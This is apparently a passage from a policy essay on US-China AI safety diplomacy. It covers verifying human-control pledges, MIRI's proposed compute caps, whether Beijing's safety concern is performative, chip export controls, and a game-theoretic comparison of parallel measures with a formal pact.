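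Cheating would be close to undetectable. The same drone can wait for approval or attack on its own, depending on its software, and the explosion looks the same either way. A rival might infer that no human was involved if a weapon responded faster than a person could, but only after fighting had begun. Before a war, it has to rely on doctrine, training exercises and what officers write. The United States publishes more about these than China does. For example, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is public and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Chinese analysts therefore have more to compare with the pledge, which puts China in a better position to accuse the United States of cheating than the reverse.

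Whether unequal knowledge undermines an agreement depends on how tempted each side is to break it. Neither government would want a machine to start a nuclear war, even if the other had put a computer in control of its missiles. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons therefore needs little checking, which may be why the two governments could put it in writing in 2024. On the battlefield, speed can decide who wins. An army that expected fighting to become too fast for humans to follow, as some Chinese strategists did after AlphaGo, would want to automate as soon as it suspected that its enemy had. This is the security dilemma again, because neither side could see whether the other was holding back.

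Better knowledge would help with definitions, because each side could learn which systems the other considers covered, but it wouldn't make the promise enforceable. The planned memorandum between the two militaries might do more in a crisis, if one side could quickly ask whether a person had ordered an attack and get an answer from someone with access to the facts. Xinhua reported in September that the two militaries would sign it "as soon as possible".

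### Verified limits on development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the most detailed proposals for a formal pact. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Governments would also move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to monitored sites.

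The chip limit is low because larger clusters could reach the banned training size quickly. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned size, so small hidden clusters would pose little danger. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and Huawei's whole campus at Horinger, with roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need less than nine hours.

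Satellites couldn't reveal a run that short, and they would probably miss a cluster of a thousand chips. Each side would therefore need inspectors or special hardware to learn where nearly all of the other's chips are and what they are doing. Each side could also partly check the other by tracking chip sales, which the United States can see better because American companies design many of the chips in use in China.

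Even if the United States and China knew exactly what chips the other had, they would still disagree about where to set a limit, because the limit would decide which country leads. If no site could exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million, would lose 91% of its capacity and China's Horinger site would lose nothing. If every site had to halve its capacity instead, China would be accepting a permanent place behind the United States.

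On the same day he described the human-control agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Verified limits also bring back the commitment problem, since a country that secretly made a breakthrough could then ignore whatever it had signed. Sheehan doesn't expect binding agreements with real force for now, though he concedes that his modest approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

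### Whether China's concern is genuine

American sceptics doubt even the modest measures. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is among those who call China's stated concern about AI safety performative. On this view, talking about safety wins Beijing goodwill and a place in the negotiations, and may win it some relief from American export controls, while Chinese laboratories carry on as before.

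Some of the record supports the view that Chinese concern about AI safety is performative. In 2024 the Chinese delegation used the Geneva talks to protest against American restrictions. Before the September 2026 summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha. But the Trump administration also rejected a slowdown in the same weeks. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A Chinese sceptic could use similar evidence to call American concern performative.

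Sheehan wants the dialogue to build confidence in the other side's *understanding* of the technology, its risks and how to reduce them. It doesn't have to settle what Beijing intends. Americans shouldn't believe Chinese officials just because they say they take a danger "very seriously". But he argues that a few hours of detailed questions often show whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. Together with a sober analysis of China's interests, this would help Americans predict what China might do.

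How much such a conversation can reveal depends on who is answering. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is serious about some risk, and that a serious government's experts would give convincing answers 90% of the time. If the experts of a government that was only pretending to be serious would give convincing answers 30% of the time, hearing such answers raises the official's estimate to 67%. But China has scientists who understand AI risks very well, whether or not the Communist Party listens to them. If a government that was pretending could send these scientists and convince its questioners 70% of the time, the estimate rises only to 46%.

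So the sceptics and Sheehan can both be right. Good answers show that China has the knowledge to act, which was in some doubt, but they are weaker evidence that it will. Actions that require China to give something up would be better evidence. If a Chinese regulator held back a popular model because it had failed a safety test, or if a company delayed a model that was ready for release by months, it would be hard to call China's concern for safety performative. Americans could learn this from Chinese regulations, company announcements and release dates, without any dialogue. Better knowledge could therefore settle much of this dispute, but only if China takes actions that others can observe.

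### The Chinese case and the argument over chips

Xiao Qian and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing have long made the Chinese case for cooperation to Americans. Their dialogue with the Brookings Institution began in 2019 and led to the bilingual glossary of AI terms. They hold that both countries face the same dangers from AI and should manage them together despite their rivalry. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who led the Tsinghua side, argued this in 2020 with John Allen, then the president of Brookings, in *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks From AI*. Fu and Allen wanted the two countries to start agreeing on limits to AI in weapons while there was still time.

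Chinese officials also complain about exclusion. On 16 November a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. Yuyuan Tantian similarly wants the talks to give China full participation and let more countries be heard. Fudan University's (2026) commentary on the May summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

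American export controls are in tension with these appeals. The Commerce Department tightened them on the Monday before the Shenzhen summit and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In Beijing's view, the United States is not treating the risks as shared if it asks for cooperation on them while trying to keep China behind. Washington's view is that it can risk cooperating only because of the controls.

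Sheehan wants to keep the AI safety dialogue separate from bargaining over chips. He says Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to offer more safety in exchange for more chips. Making AI safe is a difficult and changing problem that takes a sustained desire to solve it, and he thinks a half-hearted concession to a foreign government won't be enough.

Bargaining theory gives some reason to regret this rule. Fearon thought states could usually rescue a deal by trading one issue for another, and chips are what China most wants from the United States. But if the United States traded chips for safety rules, it couldn't get the chips back once they had shipped, whereas China could relax its rules the following year. Rented computing power, which the November rules restricted, would suit such a bargain better because the United States could cut it off if China broke the agreement.

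China wants access to technology that the United States wants to deny it, and neither could trust the other to keep a bargain for long. Each government already understands the other's position quite well, so more knowledge won't end the dispute.

### Parallel steps or a pact

The choice between Sheehan's parallel approach and a formal pact depends on how much of the benefit of safety each country keeps for itself. Suppose that an AI disaster in either country would cost each of them 100. A measure that lowers the chance of a disaster at home by two percentage points is then worth 2 to the country that takes it, and another 2 to its rival:

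| Measure | Cost | Net gain from acting alone | Net gain to each if both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay risky releases | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cancel large training runs | 5 | −3 | −1 |

The costs in this example are invented. Both countries would test their models without any agreement, so the parallel approach is enough for testing. A pact would be useful for delaying releases, because neither country would delay alone but both would gain if both did. Yet each would be tempted to break the pact, since it would save 3 by cheating and lose only 2. The pact would therefore need a way to check compliance and a penalty of more than 1. Delaying may also let a rival get ahead, which would raise both the cost of delaying and the temptation to cheat.

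Learning more about the danger itself can make a pact unnecessary. If shared research showed that delaying a risky release lowers the chance of disaster by four points instead of two, the delay would be worth 4 to the country that made it, and each country would choose to delay on its own. This is the best argument for Sheehan's approach, in which the two countries first improve each other's understanding of the risks. But the approach is limited, because a government that understands the danger perfectly may still go ahead when most of the harm would fall on other countries, or when being second looks almost as bad as a disaster.

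Some of the pressure for a joint arrangement comes from outside the two national governments. Guancha reports that the heads of American AI companies have called for the two countries to coordinate their safety standards. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could move first while the federal government was slow, building trust and a framework that others might adopt later. Many leading American laboratories are in California, so its rules would apply to them. But a state can't make promises to Beijing on behalf of the American military or lift export controls.
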